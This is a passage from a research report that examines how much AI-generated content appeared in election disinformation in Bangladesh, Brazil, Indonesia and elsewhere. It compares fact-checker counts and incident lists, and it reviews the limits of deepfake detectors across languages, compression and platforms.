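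The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, found 97 AI items on Facebook between mid-December and mid-January. The New Nation describes them as distinct pieces of political content from a network of pages, profiles and groups. In one example from the original investigation, Bubun and Ayon's *Onslaught of AI content aims to sway voters*, a police officer at a staged press conference predicts that Jamaat will win 200 seats. The Daily Star also documented 220 cases of disinformation in the same month, according to Dawn's *Bangladesh election* (2026). The 97 items seem to be a separate collection of AI political content rather than part of the 220, so dividing one by the other, which gives 44 per cent, probably doesn't measure AI's share of disinformation.

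A much larger count covers the first half of January 2026. Abrar and Islam, in *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, studied 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly posted AI videos, along with their linked YouTube and TikTok accounts. They found 576 AI videos on Facebook, 181 on YouTube and 50 on TikTok. The total of 807 counts some videos more than once because they were posted on more than one platform. Some of the videos were general political promotion or other material rather than election campaigning.

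About 60 per cent of the Facebook videos had no AI label. The labels on the rest were visible only in Facebook's main app, not on a computer or in the simpler Facebook Lite. On YouTube 94 per cent of the videos had no label, and on TikTok none had one. These figures are a good measure of how poorly the platforms labelled AI content from these accounts. They do not measure AI's share of campaign material, because Dismislab chose the pages because they posted AI videos.

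Many of the videos featured synthetic voters who told the camera how they would vote. In one, an old man in a market says he will vote for the BNP because its welfare cards will spare him from working as a day labourer. In another, a woman in a village prefers Jamaat because its symbol, the scales, stands for justice. Plenty of real voters held these opinions, so a fact-checker has no false statement to rebut. But an unlabelled video is still deceptive if viewers are meant to take the speaker for a real person.

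Other videos made accusations against the BNP. *They look like voters. They're AI* (Rabbi, 2026) describes a Facebook page, Uttorbongo Television, that posted 35 pro-Jamaat clips that Dismislab judged to be AI-made or AI-edited. A 28-second clip of a fruit seller criticising the BNP had more than 8 million views. In another, a disabled woman says BNP leaders took money from her to arrange a benefit card. The video appears to use the image of a garment worker injured in the 2013 Rana Plaza factory collapse.

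Dismislab had good evidence that the clips were synthetic. Besides visible flaws such as meaningless Bangla lettering, it found the invisible SynthID watermark that some Google tools add to AI content. It is less clear whether the parties were involved. An administrator of three pages in the study by Abrar and Islam said the motive was to see an Islamic party in power, though the pages also earned some money.

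The EU Election Observation Mission found the same kind of content. It had identified 161 AI-generated videos by its *Preliminary Statement* (2026), two days after the vote, and 173 by its final report. More than half promoted Jamaat and a fifth promoted the BNP, while the rest contained invented statements and cloned politicians' voices. The observers concluded that people had used AI to "mimic organic support at scale". They followed some 900 Facebook pages and nearly 300 TikTok accounts and recorded more than 500,000 posts, but they don't report checking every post for AI, so dividing 173 by 500,000 would not give AI's share.

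The Election Commission reported by far the largest figure. It had identified 86,000 pieces of AI-generated misinformation by 2 February, according to DigiBanglaTech's *EC Detects 86,000 AI-Driven Misinformation Contents Ahead of February 12 Polls* (2026). The data came from eMonitor+, a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) monitoring tool. The article does not explain how the tool classified posts as false or AI-generated, or whether it counted copies of the same post separately.

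The 86,000 figure looks more like a count of harmful posts in general. The tool classified 36,000 of them as violent or hateful, whereas most of the videos the EU observers found promoted a party. About 90 per cent of the posts were on Facebook and the rest on X, with none from TikTok or YouTube, where synthetic voters also appeared. The total is about 1,600 items a day, compared with the two AI-made political falsehoods a day that nine fact-checking organisations found. Fact-checkers miss a great deal, but the gap is so wide that the two counts probably measured different things. Monitoring software often uses AI to sort posts, so "AI-driven" may originally have described the tool. Unless the Commission or UNDP publishes the method, the 86,000 should not be cited as a count of AI content.

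| Figure | Source | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Global Voices | AI fakes that fact-checkers debunked, including edited photocards | December to February |
| 97 | Bubun and Ayon | AI political content from a network of Facebook accounts | Mid-December to mid-January |
| 150 | Raso | AI items among 1,185 political falsehoods | 11 December to 20 February |
| 173 | EU Election Observation Mission | AI political videos on monitored accounts | The election period |
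| Over 800 | Abrar and Islam | AI videos from 21 Facebook pages and linked accounts, with repeats | 1 to 15 January |
| 86,000 | DigiBanglaTech | Posts flagged by a monitoring tool, method unexplained | 11 December to 2 February |

The 150 is the only figure in the table whose source also counted non-AI items, so it is the only one that can be used to calculate AI's share.

### Other explanations for the rise

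Nine organisations were checking claims in 2026, up from four in 2024, which would have raised the total even if people had posted the same amount of disinformation. That is a 2.25-fold increase, and the number of non-AI election falsehoods they found each day rose about 2.3-fold. By this crude comparison, non-AI disinformation about the election may not have grown at all, and AI would account for nearly all of the real increase. But the five additional organisations probably added proportionally fewer fact-checks, because Rumor Scanner, which seems to produce more than any of the others, was in both studies. On the wider political count, non-AI items rose fivefold, which is much harder to explain by the additional organisations.

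Dismislab could test this by recounting its 2026 data using only the four organisations from the 2024 study. The AI share would probably change less than the total, unless the newer organisations are particularly interested in AI. Earlier annual totals have a similar problem, since Dismislab's 2023 review used seven fact-checking sites (Das, 2024, *Bangladesh 2023*).

The competitive race in 2026 is another plausible explanation. Rahman and Dip thought disinformation lacked momentum in 2024 because everyone knew who would win. Nearly two-thirds of the items they studied either attacked the reputation of politicians and parties or claimed that foreign governments, the army or prominent citizens were intervening. Few votes were in doubt, so there was little reason to invent voters. Competition could therefore have raised AI's share of disinformation in 2026 as well as the total amount. Bangladesh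 had not held a competitive election since 2008, so there is no recent one from before modern AI to compare with 2026.

The uprising affected misinformation before the 2026 campaign began. Fact-checkers published 58 per cent more reports on Bangladesh in 2024 than in 2023, according to *Misinformation trends and narratives in Bangladesh's tumultuous 2024* (Raso and Das, 2025). The surge came in August, the month Hasina fell (The Daily Star, *Misinformation rise by 58pc in 2024*, 2025). The 2024 percentage increase was almost twice that of 2025, when realistic AI video became easy to make. According to the EU observers, activists had also built networks of anonymous profiles, influencers and imitation news pages to get around censorship during the uprising. By 2026 these networks were largely serving partisan interests, and many had millions of followers, to whom they could distribute forged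 photocards as easily as AI videos.

Better tools are the most convincing explanation for the rise in AI's share, especially among videos. Prothom Alo notes that AI was less advanced and less accessible at the start of 2024. The Daily Star's *AI dominates pre-election campaigns in Bangladesh* reports that by June 2025 Dismislab had found 70 AI campaign videos from just eleven days, many made with Google's Veo 3 video generator. The videos already featured fictional rickshaw pullers, fruit sellers and clerics. Fact-checkers also had better tools by 2026, so they may have recognised AI that they would have missed in 2024. But the fakes of 2024 were amateurish and easy to spot, while the best of 2026 may have escaped notice.

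## Do Latin America, Southeast Asia and worldwide case lists show the same pattern?

Brazil's fact-checking records show a similar rise to those of India and Bangladesh. Fewer than one in twenty of the items the Brazilian agency Lupa checked in 2024 involved AI, compared with about a quarter in 2025. Worldwide lists of AI cases are better known than these national records, but they can't show AI's share of disinformation. They can help show what people did with AI in elections and whether they needed it.

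### How a case gets onto a list

Before a case appears on an incident list, somebody has to notice the content and suspect AI. A journalist or fact-checker then has to write about it where the list's compilers will find it, and the compilers have to accept the evidence. A case can drop out at any of these steps, especially if it isn't in English.

The American magazine WIRED compiled one of these lists for the 2024 elections. Its method note, *AI Election Project Methodology and Submission Information*, calls the list "almost certainly an undercount". WIRED's staff included a case only if they or another outlet were highly certain that someone had used AI. A video of a dead politician endorsing a living candidate would easily pass that test, but the disputed voice recordings from Nigeria's 2023 election might not. WIRED also accepted submissions, which favours places where it has readers.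 Its staff acknowledged that AI may be easier to recognise in video than in audio or text.

The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images*, a map of election deepfakes that begins in September 2023, leaves out AI-written text. Its staff find cases mainly through news alerts and other public collections, and they concentrate on English-language media. If only a small local outlet has reported a deepfake, they look for a second source before adding it. They record several deepfakes with the same narrative as one entry, so the 35 pro-Jamaat clips from a single Bangladeshi Facebook page would probably count once, if they appeared at all.

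Rest of World, a publication that covers technology outside the West, started a tracker partly to correct this bias. Its staff told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that Western outlets were paying less attention to elections in Latin America, Africa and Asia. Researchers who ran an archive of submitted AI content wrote for Brookings that the information environment is too fragmented and opaque for anyone to easily build a comprehensive collection.

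### The 78 cases, and what they would have cost without AI

In an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases on WIRED's list. These included satire, chatbots that gave wrong answers to sincere questions, and candidates who openly used AI to translate speeches. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to report news the government disliked without risking retribution. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, they seemed to want to improve the material rather than to mislead.

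Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make something similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. The best-known case was a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Every recipient heard the same recording, so one session with an impersonator would have been enough. A video on WIRED's list turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

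Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that AI has not fundamentally changed political misinformation. Besides citing the low cost of alternatives, they argue that distribution limits misinformation more than production does, and that false content mostly appeals to people who already agree with it and so don't need a polished fake. They add that this argument may apply best in polarised, close races where the main parties are equally able to reach voters. Brazil in 2026 probably fits, but Bangladesh's one-sided vote in 2024 does not.

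The cost estimates are good evidence that each of these 39 fakes could have been made without AI, but weaker evidence that people would have made as many without it. At $200 each for an actor and an editor, the 576 AI videos that Dismislab found on 21 Bangladeshi Facebook pages in two weeks of January 2026 would have cost about $115,000. Labour is much cheaper in Bangladesh than in the United States, but even at $20 each they would have cost about $11,500, or nearly $550 a page for two weeks. A large party could afford that, but a volunteer running a page that earns a little money probably couldn't, and would have made fewer videos or something simpler.

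Price matters even more to people who post fakes for fun or out of conviction, since many of them would not pay $20 for one video. In Brazil's 2026 campaign, ordinary users were responsible for much of the AI content that Lupa found, according to Portal iG's *Mesmo proibidos, deepfakes tomam conta das redes antes da eleição* (2026). Hiring an actor also takes time and means that another person knows the video is fake.

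The argument that AI adds little because cheap alternatives already exist is stronger for text and still images than for video. Human-written posts were already cheap in Kenya before ChatGPT, and a forged news card takes minutes to make from a template, so AI saves little money on either. This may help explain why forged cards still far outnumbered AI fakes in Bangladesh in 2026. Cheap alternatives are therefore a good reason to doubt that AI transformed disinformation as a whole, but they don't show that it added nothing to the supply of fake video.

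Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 78 cases is surprisingly few, which could mean either that deepfakes were rare or that the list missed many. They note that the German Marshall Fund's list is of a similar size, with 133 entries. But both lists rely heavily on English-language reporting and would tend to miss the same cases, so their similar size is only weak evidence that few are missing. None of the 39 deceptive cases was expensive to copy without AI, but even if they were a random sample, up to about 7 per cent of all deceptive cases could be.

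Personalised content may be such a case. An impersonator would have needed weeks to record the personal greetings that BJP volunteers received in Rajasthan. The BJP's videos were ordinary campaigning, but someone could use the same method to deceive.

### Worldwide totals and poorer countries

IPIE listed 215 incidents in 50 countries, and a scientific panel vetted them. The source of 46 per cent is unknown. Candidates and parties produced 25 per cent, and foreign actors produced 20 per cent.

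CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* wrongly describes all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation. IPIE counted every reported political use of generative AI, including efforts to inform voters. It found that 69 per cent of the incidents were portrayed as harmful, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan judged only half of WIRED's cases deceptive. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because a chatbot that gives the wrong polling date can do harm without anyone intending to deceive, and journalists are more likely to write about AI when it seems dangerous. Trauthig said that it remained difficult to measure AI's effect on particular elections.

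CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, also gives some of IPIE's figures by country. India and the United States had 30 incidents each, and six other countries had at least ten. These eight countries had at least 120 of the 215 incidents, which leaves at most 95 for the other 42 countries. The countries with the fewest incidents, in some cases only one, included Madagascar, Mauritania and Mozambique, but also Belgium and Finland. Most of the countries with no incidents have small populations.

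AI disinformation was not necessarily rare in Mozambique. The country has about six times as many people as Finland, but a much smaller share of them are online, and the international press pays less attention to its elections. CIVICUS mentions both explanations for low counts, along with restrictions on free expression. It also doesn't break down its figures by national income, so they don't show whether poorer countries as a group had fewer incidents.

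The number of cases found depends a lot on the method used, even in a country with a large English-language press. In India, DGAP found 62 cases and IPIE found 30. The gap is presumably wider in countries where most political reporting is in a language the compilers don't read.

Combining lists doesn't solve this. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) merged two trackers of the 2024 elections and sorted the cases into seven practices: informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, impostering and spoofing. The categories usefully distinguish a cloned politician from a translated speech, but their sizes still reflect which cases attracted public attention.

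A newer University of Girona study of incidents from 2023 onwards found malicious uses of AI in elections in almost half of the world's countries, according to Diari Catalunya's *Malicious AI use in elections affects almost half of the world's countries*. That is lower than IPIE's four-fifths, but it doesn't suggest a decline, because IPIE also counted harmless uses and looked only at countries that held competitive national elections in 2024.

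Counts that include ordinary fakes are a better way to compare rich and poor countries. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found that cheapfakes were seven times as common as AI-generated content in 2024, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, so AI content made up at most about 12 per cent of the misinformation the project documented. In BOOM's count for India's general election, the share was just under 5 per cent. India may have had a lower AI share than the United States, but the American figure is an upper limit and the two organisations chose their cases differently.

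### Brazil between two elections

ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology institute, says in a guide for journalists that the predicted mass use of deepfakes did not happen when Brazilians elected mayors and councillors in October 2024. Older forms of disinformation prevailed, such as misleadingly cut videos and content taken out of context. International IDEA (2025), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, studied the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico and found that people used AI both to mislead voters and to engage them. It was particularly concerned about AI-assisted abuse, which fell disproportionately on women and LGBTQIA+ candidates.

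The best numbers come from Lupa. In 2024, 39 of its checks, or 4.6 per cent, involved AI-generated content, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). In 2025 the number rose fourfold to 159, or about 25 per cent of checks. The totals were 839 items in 2024 and 617 in 2025, according to AcademicJobs. The rise is too large to be due to chance, and it resembles those in India and Bangladesh.

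| Fact-checkers | What they counted | Earlier AI share | Later AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lupa, Brazil | Checked items on all subjects | 2024: 39 of 839 (4.6%) | 2025: 159 of 617 (about 26%) |
| BOOM, India | Fact-checks on all subjects | 2024: 108 of 1,291 (8.4%) | 2025: 219 of 1,067 (20.5%) |
| Four, then nine organisations, Bangladesh | Distinct election falsehoods | January 2024: 3 of 157 (1.9%) | February 2026: about 63 of 528 (12%) |

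The purpose of the AI content also changed. In 2024 people in Brazil, as in India, used AI mainly for scams, such as fake celebrity adverts for fraudulent websites. According to Agência Brasil, a third of the AI items had an ideological slant that year, compared with almost 45 per cent in 2025. The number of ideological items therefore rose from about 13 to about 70, or from 1.5 to 11 per cent of everything Lupa checked. The most frequent targets in 2025 were President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, his predecessor Jair Bolsonaro and the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes.

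Most of the increase seems to have come after the first few months of 2025. In a talk that May, Lupa's director reported 35 AI items among 198 checks so far that year, or 17.7 per cent (Leal (2025), in *Enfrentando deepfakes*). Subtracting these from the annual totals leaves 124 of 419 for the rest of the year, about 30 per cent. This estimate is approximate, because her figures for 2024 differ slightly from those Lupa published later. But the timing fits the arrival of better video generators, which Bangladeshi campaigners were using by June 2025.

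Lupa's figures don't show that the volume of disinformation grew. AI items rose by 120, but non-AI items fell by 342, from 800 to 458. Some people may have switched to AI, but 2025 also had no elections, and Lupa may have had less to check or fewer fact-checkers. The drop in non-AI items also accounts for part of the rise in AI's share. If Lupa had checked 800 non-AI items again in 2025, the 159 AI items would have made up about 17 per cent of the total, still more than three times the 2024 share.

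A change in where Lupa found its material may have contributed. Almost 90 per cent of the falsehoods it checked in 2024 had spread on WhatsApp, compared with 46 per cent in 2025, while the short-video platforms TikTok and Kwai became more important. A fact-checker who examines more short videos will probably find more AI-generated content even if nothing else has changed.

### The campaign of 2026

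For the 2026 election, Lupa set up a separate project, VigIA, to track AI content. It recorded 920 items between 16 August and 28 September (Bezerra, *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições*, 2026) and classed 554 as deepfakes (Jornal de Brasília, *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa*, 2026). The main targets were Lula and his opponent Flávio Bolsonaro, Jair Bolsonaro's son (Caniato, *A enxurrada de deepfakes de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no primeiro turno*, 2026). The total had reached 1,423 by 24 October, the day before the runoff, which Lula won (The Rio Times, *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts*, 2026).

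These numbers are large, but they don't measure disinformation. An AI label appeared on 371 of the first 920 items, according to Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026). A labelled post can still make a false claim, but the label tells viewers that the footage isn't real. Labelling also seems to have improved. The Rio Times reports that 54 per cent of all 1,423 posts had no label, which implies that more than half of those added after 28 September had one. The pace hardly changed between the two periods, from about 21 items a day to 19, so there is no sign of a surge before the runoff.

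The most common use of AI in Brazil's campaign was to fake endorsements of candidates, in deepfakes that gained millions of views, according to Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026). Fake endorsements are not new, but cloning makes it easy to copy a celebrity's face and voice. Capoccia's *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione* (2026) reports that both sides also circulated deepfakes of journalists and AI avatars of invented analysts. These analysts resemble the synthetic voters in Bangladesh.

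Between February and June, before the official campaign, Lupa and the São Paulo university FAAP found at least 40 viral AI-made political videos and images, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). The difference between these 40 items and VigIA's 920 is not evidence of a twentyfold increase, because the earlier study looked for content that had gone viral and the later one had a dedicated tracker. Another monitor, the Observatório IA nas Eleições, found that Flávio Bolsonaro and his Liberal Party led the political use of deepfakes before the campaign (Motta, *Flávio e PL lideram uso político de deepfakes na pré-campanha, revela levantamento*, 2026), but this gives little indication of how much of their output was false.

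Brazil's electoral court uses yet another definition. Its rules ban deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown is dead or fictitious, according to guidance from MPF, the federal prosecution service. Bangladesh's videos of synthetic fruit sellers would probably be illegal in Brazil, and so might a flattering AI-generated video of a candidate that deceives nobody. A count of the court's deepfake cases would therefore measure breaches of the AI rules, and it would depend on who complained. Dividing that count by a fact-checker's total would not give AI's share of disinformation.

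The 1,423 posts have the same problem. VigIA collected only AI content, so its total can't show whether AI's share was higher in the 2026 election than in 2024. It probably was, given the jump in Lupa's ordinary checks in 2025. But even a proper comparison would need care, because the elections were so different. The 2024 election consisted of thousands of local races, and a national agency would miss many fakes about small-town mayors. The 2026 race centred on two famous men with hours of footage to clone, so AI's share might have been higher even with the tools of 2024.

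Lupa plans to publish its disinformation review every year, so an edition covering 2026 could provide the missing total. The most useful figure would be AI's share of its election checks from mid-August until the final vote, calculated the same way for both years.

Conventional methods of misleading voters continued. Lupa studied politicians' statements over five election cycles and reported in July 2026 that selective cuts, deliberate omissions and disputes over context were becoming more frequent, as politicians distorted true information instead of telling outright lies (O Popular).

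The dispute after the runoff followed this pattern. A Supreme Court judge had kept polling stations open for two extra hours because of transport problems, and Flávio Bolsonaro said the change made the result invalid. His own campaign had also asked for an extension, because of heavy rain, according to Capoccia. Some lawyers questioned the legal basis for the decision, but that is not evidence of fraud. Social media users nevertheless presented the extension as proof of a rigged election. They were misrepresenting a real event, and AI would have added little.

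### Indonesia's cartoon candidate

The best-known use of AI in Indonesia's February 2024 election was a likeable cartoon of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, who won the presidency. Hardly anyone mistook the cartoon for a real image. Kapoor and Narayanan describe it as a way to soften his image rather than spread false information, and argue that drawing one without AI would also have cost very little. Candidates also paid for a service that used ChatGPT to write speeches and plan strategy, according to the American technology-policy group CDT (2025).

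*AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) lists Indonesia, India and Pakistan among the countries where AI use was more prolific that year, but found AI disinformation less common and less effective than people had expected. International IDEA's *Safeguarding Democracy* (2025) has seven case studies of the 2024 elections, covering Bangladesh, Ghana, Indonesia, Mexico, Mongolia, Pakistan and South Africa. International IDEA concluded that generative AI had not yet seriously affected campaigning in these countries.

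That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Prabowo's campaign unless it refers mainly to deception. A cartoon can give voters a misleading impression of a candidate's past, but it makes no factual claim that a fact-checker could rate false. A count of AI among fact-checked claims would therefore omit Prabowo's cartoon, although it may have helped him more than any deepfake did.

The accounts of the avatar and the speechwriting service don't include a total count of Indonesian disinformation, so they can't show whether AI's share of it rose. The presidential election of April 2019 would be a natural baseline, because Prabowo was a candidate then too and modern image generators did not yet exist. With a fact-checking archive that covers both campaigns, researchers could count AI items and ordinary fakes the same way for each.

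## How much AI-made content do the counts miss?

An archive's count of AI items includes only those that somebody recognised as AI-made. A fact-checker who debunks a false picture without noticing that AI made it will probably file it as an ordinary doctored image. The total number of items stays the same, but AI's share comes out too low.

### How people identify AI content

The simplest way to identify AI-made content is to look for visible flaws, as Garimella and Chauchard did with viral WhatsApp messages from 2023, but this works less well as the software improves. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes an AI video of a news anchor discussing Ecuador's referendum, with steady lighting, complex camera movements and believable gestures. Small changes to a real photograph are also hard to see. Wojciak and anlen cite a subtly altered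 image of Nigerian officials at the Tokyo International Conference on African Development.

Both authors work for WITNESS, a human rights organisation. Its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force has passed suspicious files from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic specialists since March 2023. Specialists can compare a disputed voice with genuine recordings of the same person, but many local candidates have too few recordings for this. A native Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm that a recording of Bolivia's former president Evo Morales was authentic, but in other cases the specialists didn't know the local language, so they had to rely on their software and could not spot its mistakes.

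That software gives a file a score for how likely it is to be AI-made. Audio detectors often rely on traces above 8 kHz, which the GSM and Opus formats discard to save bandwidth, according to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025). WhatsApp uses Opus for voice notes. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested an image detector made by their own company, BitMind. Given one fake and one real image, it scored the fake higher 94 per cent of the time. This fell to 86 per cent after compression and 80 per cent after shrinking.

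Compression alone is a moderate problem for detectors. *Celeb-DF++* (2025) reports an average drop in performance of 7.5 per cent for video under heavy compression. Re-recording seems to be worse. In *AUDDT* (2025), an audio detector that was over 90 per cent accurate on standard tests was only 8.7 per cent accurate on played-back recordings. WITNESS received one alleged WhatsApp conversation involving Morales as a recording of the audio playing on another device.

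Clips that mix real and synthetic material cause a different problem, because a detector may judge the whole file by one part of it. In a test described in *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2026), researchers replaced about three seconds of a real conversation with a clone of the same speaker's voice, and their system could not reliably locate the insertion. Three seconds is long enough to add a threat or a bribe to a genuine phone call. For video, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) found in *BabelFake* that detectors did substantially worse when a fake face accompanied authentic audio.

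Some AI tools add an invisible watermark or attach provenance data, a record of how a file was made. Either one is strong evidence that a file is AI-made, but their absence is weak evidence that it isn't, since many tools add neither and a screenshot removes the record. A missing platform label is also weak evidence, as the unlabelled videos in Bangladesh showed.

### Detectors on Asian and African voices and faces

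Most of these tests measure a detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when it is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. A detector with a rate of 50 per cent does no better than guessing at random.

In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic audio test, using 24,529 clips of 180 public figures from seven platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and X. The clips averaged about four seconds and covered 14 languages, but not Bengali, Urdu or any African language. Nine of the eleven detectors had error rates below 8 per cent on a standard laboratory test, but all eleven had rates between 40 and 50 per cent on these clips. Some of these errors may be due to wrong labels. The team classed certain clips as fake because the words were clearly out of character, but a human impersonator could have spoken them.

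Hindi was not much harder than English in that test. The mismatch between the training data and the test seems to matter more than the language itself. *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM* (Girish, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found the same. The team made fakes in 12 Indian languages by passing real speech through the software that compresses and rebuilds sound in many AI voice systems. A detector trained on English had an error rate of 10 per cent on English fakes and 40 per cent on the Indian ones. Training it on Indian speech cut its error rate on the Indian fakes to 12 per cent, and the team's own model reached 3 per cent. But the detector trained on Indian speech had an error rate of 30 per cent on English.

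In *DeepFense* (2026), one family of detectors had error rates of about 15 per cent on Swahili, while two others had about 2 per cent. When the detectors were trained differently, German was the hardest of 23 languages for every system, so there is no reason to assume that African languages are always harder. Accents are also a gap, as *IndieFake Dataset* (2025) notes that widely used audio test sets lack Indian speakers, including those speaking English.

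The evidence is mixed on whether detectors do worse on non-white faces. In *TalkingHeadBench* (2025), detectors were 82 per cent accurate on faces that software classified as African American, 87 per cent on Indian faces and 88 per cent on white faces. Dubey and Tyagi (2025), in *Are Detectors Fair to Indian IP-AIGC?*, used Gemini and ChatGPT to give Indian people new clothes and backgrounds while keeping their faces. Two detectors had error rates of 12 to 47 per cent on these images. Further training on other Indian fakes raised the error rates to between 45 and 68 per cent, apparently because the detectors had learned the quirks of older generators. The study didn't test non-Indian faces for comparison, so it can't show that the detectors were biased.

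| Test | Material | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Social media audio, 14 languages | 40–50%; 28% with the best training data |
| Li and colleagues | The Hindi clips, three detectors | 37–47% |
| Girish and colleagues | Laboratory audio, 12 Indian languages | 40% with English training; 3–12% with Indian training |
| *DeepFense* | Swahili audio | About 2% or 15%, depending on the type of detector |
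| Dubey and Tyagi | AI-edited Indian faces | 12–47%; 45–68% after further training |

Newer detectors make few errors in laboratory tests. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper by the company that developed the model, reports an error rate of 0.23 per cent on 906,068 clips in 13 languages, none of them Hindi. However, all the fakes in that test came from open-source generators, and detectors with similarly low laboratory error rates failed on Li and colleagues' social media clips.

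In September 2025, *Fit for Purpose?* tested commercial detection tools on real-world political content, mostly American, and found accuracy of 49 to 94 per cent on images and 45 to 77 per cent on video. Calling every video fake would have scored about 82 per cent, because most of them were. But the paper also counted Photoshop edits and cartoons as fake, and a tool that looks for AI may be right not to flag those.

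AI content is harder to count when it is rare, because researchers must set their detectors strictly to avoid mostly false alarms. When Miyachi and Uys limited their detector to wrongly flagging 1 per cent of real videos, it caught only 24 per cent of fake videos that had circulated in 2024. At that setting, if 100 of 10,000 videos were AI-made, it would find 24 of them and wrongly flag 99 real ones.

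### Cases that specialists could not settle

WITNESS reports that some of the most advanced detection tools gave no reliable result in 36 per cent of the cases its response force analysed. The causes included heavy compression and unrepresentative training data. People send the force files that they couldn't resolve themselves, and some of those files are genuine, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary fact-checking misses AI-made content. It does show that many cases would remain unresolved even with access to specialists.

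*TRIED* (2025), by anlen and Wojciak, describes several problems with AI detection tools. Darker skin and strong compression together hindered the analysis of a video of a Ghanaian politician. Low-quality recordings from Nigeria and Uganda produced inconclusive results. In Sudan, detectors failed on a suspected walkie-talkie recording because radio audio differed from their training data, and in another case a tool could not process the local language.

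Fact-checkers without specialist help have fewer options. Many tools charge per check or by subscription, and one voice tool required users to know the programming language Python. Free detectors also mislabel real content as fake, as some did with an authentic video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar. WITNESS has since set up its first regional force, for Brazil's 2026 elections, according to WITNESS's *News and Events*.

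Fact-checkers may not publish an inconclusive investigation, so unresolved cases can be missing from their archives. Debunking an old photograph, by contrast, can take minutes with a reverse image search, which gives editors good reason to choose the photograph when money is short. The staff cuts that many fact-checking organisations made in 2025 could therefore lower AI's measured share of checks as well as the total number.

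### What researchers are allowed to see

Better detectors can't find AI-made content in posts that researchers never obtain. On WhatsApp, researchers still depend on people who donate their messages, tiplines and the groups they can join. Public posts have also become harder to collect. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let researchers and journalists search public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's replacement, the Content Library, is open to approved academic and non-profit researchers but not to most newsrooms.

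The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms, but only to study risks within the EU, so it doesn't help someone studying an election in Nigeria or Bangladesh. Well-funded teams can still work around this, as the EU observers did when they recorded half a million posts in Bangladesh in 2026. But in 2027, a small Kenyan team repeating the 2022 study of the coastal counties could find it harder to gather the same Facebook data.

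### What American campaigns make possible

Gueorguieva and colleagues could measure AI use in US campaigns on a large scale because candidates publish so much. They found 8,171 campaign websites and 4,246 X accounts, and used the Internet Archive to recover sites that had gone offline. They got 2,076 emails from a public archive and collected the X posts through a third-party service.

Gueorguieva and colleagues' text results are particularly useful because the main studies of India and Africa couldn't identify AI-written text. A commercial detector, Pangram, flagged 7.6 per cent of 29,996 text samples as wholly or partly AI-written. The share was 8.2 per cent for X posts, 7.5 per cent for websites and 3.7 per cent for emails. They chose Pangram partly because independent evaluations had found few false positives. They also cite a 2026 Epoch AI analysis that found detectors sometimes miss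 AI text that imitates a real author.

The researchers had to discard every text that was shorter than 70 tokens (roughly 50 English words) or not in English. Many posts in a Kenyan hashtag campaign would be too short, and those in Kikuyu or Dholuo would also be excluded for their language. The researchers also left out video. In testing, their image detector missed about a third of AI images and wrongly flagged about a tenth of ordinary ones.

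Spending records are of limited help in estimating how much AI content the detectors missed. In the study, the detectors found no AI content from about half of the 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools. But most of the tools were for contacting voters or organising the campaign, so there may have been no AI content to detect.

Researchers could do much the same with candidates' official accounts in India or Kenya, at least in English. That would show how openly campaigns use AI, but it would reveal little about disinformation from influencers whose clients avoid public ties to them, or about rumours in WhatsApp groups.

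### How large the undercount could be

No study seems to have measured the undercount directly, but we can work out how poor detection must have been for the low shares of 2023 and 2024 to be badly wrong.

| Count | AI items found | Share if checkers recognised half | Share if they recognised one in five | AI is a majority only if they recognised fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral WhatsApp messages, India, 2023 | At most 23 of 1,858 (1.2%) | 2.5% | 6.2% | 1 in 40 |
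| Election falsehoods, Bangladesh, January 2024 | 3 of 157 (1.9%) | 3.8% | 9.6% | 1 in 26 |
| BOOM's election checks, India, 2024 | 12 of 258 (4.7%) | 9.3% | 23% | 1 in 11 |
| Lupa's checks, Brazil, 2024 | 39 of 839 (4.6%) | 9.3% | 23% | 1 in 11 |

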